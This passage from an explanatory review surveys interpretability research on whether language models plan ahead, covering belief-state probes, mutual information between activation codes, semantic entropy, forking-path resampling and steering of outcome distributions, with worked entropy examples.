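Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on processes with three to five hidden states and fitted a linear map from the activations to the correct belief states. One process produces two random digits and then a third that depends on both. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. The distances between the model's representations closely matched the distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched the distances between next-digit predictions much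 less well (R² = 0.31). The close match required combining activations from all layers, because the final layer had lost some distinctions that are no longer needed to predict the next digit.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) tests a more realistic case. A Gemma 2 model wrote ordinary-looking text while being steered along one of eight unrelated directions. The direction stayed the same for about 20 tokens on average, then changed to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea trained a 110-million-parameter model from scratch on this text. A linear map from the trained model's activations recovered the beliefs of an ideal observer who knew how the steering worked, with an R² of 0.49. The map identified the current direction at 58% of tokens, compared with 76% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for random guessing.

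Most of that score probably comes from recognising the current direction. A control model, trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere on the ring, still reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Only the remaining 0.08 suggests that the first model had learned which direction was likely to come next.

There is less evidence from models trained on ordinary text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched for such representations in pretrained models and found only one candidate supported by both prediction and intervention.

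A belief state is an estimate of what is producing the text, so it is closer to a forecast than a plan. Shai and colleagues showed that the models' activations contain these estimates but did not test whether the models use them to update their predictions.

### How far ahead, and which alternatives

*Internal Planning in Language Models* applies mutual information to a model's own activations, in three steps:

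1. An auxiliary network compresses a group of activations into a single code from a fixed list, and learns to do so by reconstructing the activations from the code. One code summarises the activations over the whole prompt, and another summarises the final-layer activation that determines a later token.
2. The researchers run the model on many texts and count how often each pair of codes occurs together.
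3. They calculate the mutual information from these counts and compare the results for tokens at different distances.

With only two codes for the prompt and two for a later token, 100 texts might give these counts:

| | Later code 1 | Later code 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt code 1 | 40 | 10 |
| Prompt code 2 | 10 | 40 |

The later code has an entropy of 1 bit when the prompt's code is unknown. Knowing the prompt's code makes the odds 80 to 20 and lowers the entropy to 0.72 bits, so the mutual information is 0.28 bits. If all four counts were 25, the mutual information would be zero.

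The compression discards information. On one task, a single code out of 256 replaced about 590,000 numbers. The length of the list also limits how much mutual information the method can measure, so a list of 64 codes can't reveal more than 6 bits. The researchers therefore warn against reading the mutual information as a direct measure of planning, and only compare values within one experiment. In tests where they knew the true mutual information, the method ranked the cases correctly.

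Models with the design of the smallest GPT-3 were trained on several tasks. On the artificial grammar, information about future tokens fell rapidly with distance, dropping by about four-fifths by the tenth token after the next one.

Path-finding gave a different pattern. The model read a shuffled list of links and wrote a path from point 1 to point 2, with two intermediate points in the short version and four in the long one. In the short version, the prompt's code contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first. In the long version, the amount of information stayed high along the path. The researchers suggest the model works backwards from the goal, as a model would have to do on the path-star graphs.

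The horizon therefore depends on the task, but part of the difference may come from the texts rather than the models. The links in a path-finding prompt constrain every point of the answer, while the start of a sentence in the grammar barely constrains a word ten places later. Later activations can also attend to the prompt, so the two codes may share information simply because both reflect the same links. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used probes and similarly found long horizons only on tasks with a regular structure.

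The experiment on natural text instead measured which earlier activations contain the most information about the next token. These were the most recent activations and those in the last layers. The experiment did not measure how far ahead the model looks in ordinary prose or whether it keeps alternatives.

The test for alternatives used path-finding problems with two correct paths and a decoy that ends elsewhere. The paths share no intermediate points. For problems the model had solved, the researchers divided the information about the correct path it had not taken by the information about the decoy. They did this for models trained in the usual way and models trained to predict two tokens at a time.

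| Training | Short paths: ratio | Short paths: accuracy | Long paths: ratio | Long paths: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Next two tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All the ratios are above 1, so the activations over the prompt distinguish an unused correct path from a decoy. The ratios are smaller on long paths, which the researchers interpret as information about the unused path weakening with length. But they used one code for a whole short path and averaged over single points on the long ones, so the two sets of ratios are hard to compare.

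The 60% accuracy on long paths is also lower than the 67% a model would get by avoiding the side branches and picking one of the three main routes at random, since two of those routes lead to the goal.

The ratios also don't show that the model compares the two correct paths. A model that only marks the points linked to the goal would have some information about both paths, because each contains such a point and the decoy does not. *Before the Choice* (2026) lists several possible sources of such signals. The activations may encode relations in the environment, the model may have computed where each option leads, or a decoder may have learned to reconstruct the answer.

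### Entropy over meanings

An experimenter can measure outcome entropy without access to the model's activations. They have the model finish a text many times, sort the results into outcomes and calculate the entropy from each outcome's share. The couplet example is a version of this worked by hand, in which the entropy of the rhyme fell from 1 bit to 0.47 bits after the word "like".

Semantic entropy is entropy over the meanings of a model's possible answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) to detect answers that a model makes up arbitrarily. Token entropy mixes uncertainty about what to say with uncertainty about how to phrase it (*Semantic Entropy Probes*, 2024). To separate the two, researchers sample several answers, use another model to group those that mean the same thing, and calculate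 the entropy over the groups.

Suppose a model answers the Dallas question ten times. It writes "Austin" five times, "It's Austin" three times and "Houston" twice. The entropy over wordings is 1.49 bits. The first two wordings mean the same thing, so the two meanings have shares of 0.8 and 0.2, and the semantic entropy is 0.72 bits. If the model also chose evenly between opening with "So" and "Thus", the entropy over wordings would rise but the semantic entropy would stay the same.

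Low semantic entropy means only that the model's answers agree, which, as with a rhyme that never varies, can happen without a plan.

### Resampling from every position

A single value for the whole answer doesn't show where in the text the outcome becomes settled. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, therefore estimated the distribution of outcomes at every token:

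1. The model writes one answer, which serves as the base text.
2. At each position, the experimenters take every token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten of them, and have the model write 30 continuations from each.
3. A second model extracts the final answer from every continuation.
4. The experimenters weight the answers by the probabilities of the text that led to them, which gives the outcome distribution at that position.
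5. A statistical model looks for positions where this distribution changes abruptly.

The experiments used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, on seven tasks with 30 questions each. Analysing one answer took about a million tokens.

One question required the model to identify an actress born on June 19, 1972. Early in the text, the most common outcome was the correct answer, Robin Tunney. At token 34 the model wrote "Mia", and from then on nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born on the same day in 1967. The model would have looked almost completely certain at the final tokens, although the outcome had been open a few dozen tokens earlier.

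In a physics question, the outcome stayed uncertain until much later, when the model wrote the first digit of its answer. It chose 9, which had a probability of 54%, over 8, which had 29%. The correct answer was 8.9, which is also the result of the formula the model had written in the preceding sentence. In a maths problem, the choice between an opening bracket and the word "by" changed the most common answer from $3,528 to $504, both of which were wrong.

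The statistical model detected at least one abrupt change in 63% of texts when GPT-3.5 had to join the last letters of four names, in 43% when it answered exam questions, and in none when it worked on a simple puzzle about coins.

Bigelow and colleagues suggest that forks at unexpected tokens may mean that models decide on the outcome as they write. By contrast, they argue, a person who accidentally says "hole" instead of "hotel" would be unlikely to change the story to match. As in the couplet example, a fork rules out a single fixed outcome, but the model may still represent several outcomes and prepare for each.

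With few samples, random variation can also look like a fork. If an outcome's true share is 50%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points with 30 samples and 1.6 with 1,000. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on two 8-billion-parameter models with up to 1,000 continuations per token. The outcome distribution then changed smoothly or hardly at all over most of the text, and abruptly at only a few tokens. The questions were all multiple-choice, so the results may differ for essays or long proofs.

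### What one token can settle

Before a token is sampled, the distribution over outcomes is the average of the distributions that would follow each possible token, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. Sampling the token therefore reduces outcome entropy, on average, by the mutual information between the token and the outcome. This average reduction can't exceed the next-token entropy, and it may be much smaller.

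The invented choices after "x = 12" show the difference. Here the outcome is whether the final answer is correct:

| Next token | Token entropy | Chance of a correct answer after each | Drop in outcome entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "So" or "Thus" | 1 bit | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 bits |
| "So" or "Wait" | 1 bit | 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.12 bits |
| "7" or "8" | 1 bit | 0.9 and 0.05 | 0.62 bits |

Before "So" or "Wait" is drawn, the chance of a correct answer is 0.6, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. After the draw, the entropy is 0.97 bits for "So" and 0.72 bits for "Wait", or 0.85 bits on average.

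The same limit means that resampling can't change anything at a position where the model always writes the same token. Similarly, *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that resampling an action that an AI agent always takes has no measurable effect, however decisive the action is. A model that always starts with the wrong formula would show no fork at the formula, even if replacing it would correct every answer.

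Resampling therefore shows where in the text random sampling determines the outcome. If the outcome is already certain when the model starts writing, resampling will find no such point.

### From an outcome to a plan

Any program that generates text at random, even one that draws each word from a stored table, has an outcome distribution. This distribution describes what would happen over many runs, and a model can have one without representing it during any run.

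In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to test whether the activations of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on ten maths questions could predict its outcome distribution. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the activations of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 when given the same text, because Gemma's activations reflect the text but not Llama's computation.

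At the best layer, the probe's average KL divergence from the true distribution was 0.11 with Llama's activations and 0.19 with Gemma's, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common outcome. Most of the probe's success therefore came from information that another model could also get from the text. Llama's activations may have done better because they contain information about how Llama would continue, or because Gemma's represent the problems less accurately.

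Zur and colleagues also steered Llama towards a chosen answer from different positions in the text. On a question about the sale of a book, the model wrote "loss" at token 114, and its outcome distribution shifted sharply from the correct "3% profit" to "3% loss". Steering towards the correct answer worked fairly well before that token and almost never after it. Across positions in this text, steering success correlated at 0.57 with the probability of the correct answer, both on a logarithmic scale.

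This fits the idea that steering works while the outcome is still open. But later steering may fail because the model keeps reading the word "loss" in the text, not because it has stored a decision. The steering vector also came from activations near the end of the text, where the final answer had probably already appeared. The success rate counts only final answers, so it doesn't show whether steering changed the earlier words to suit the new answer.

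Ma and Rui argue that locating a plan requires causal evidence as well as a successful probe. To get that evidence, an experimenter could use resampling to find a position where two outcomes are still likely, suppress the representation of one, and resample from the same text. If the representation guides the writing, that outcome should become rarer, and the words leading up to the ending should change to fit the other outcome, as they did when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit".
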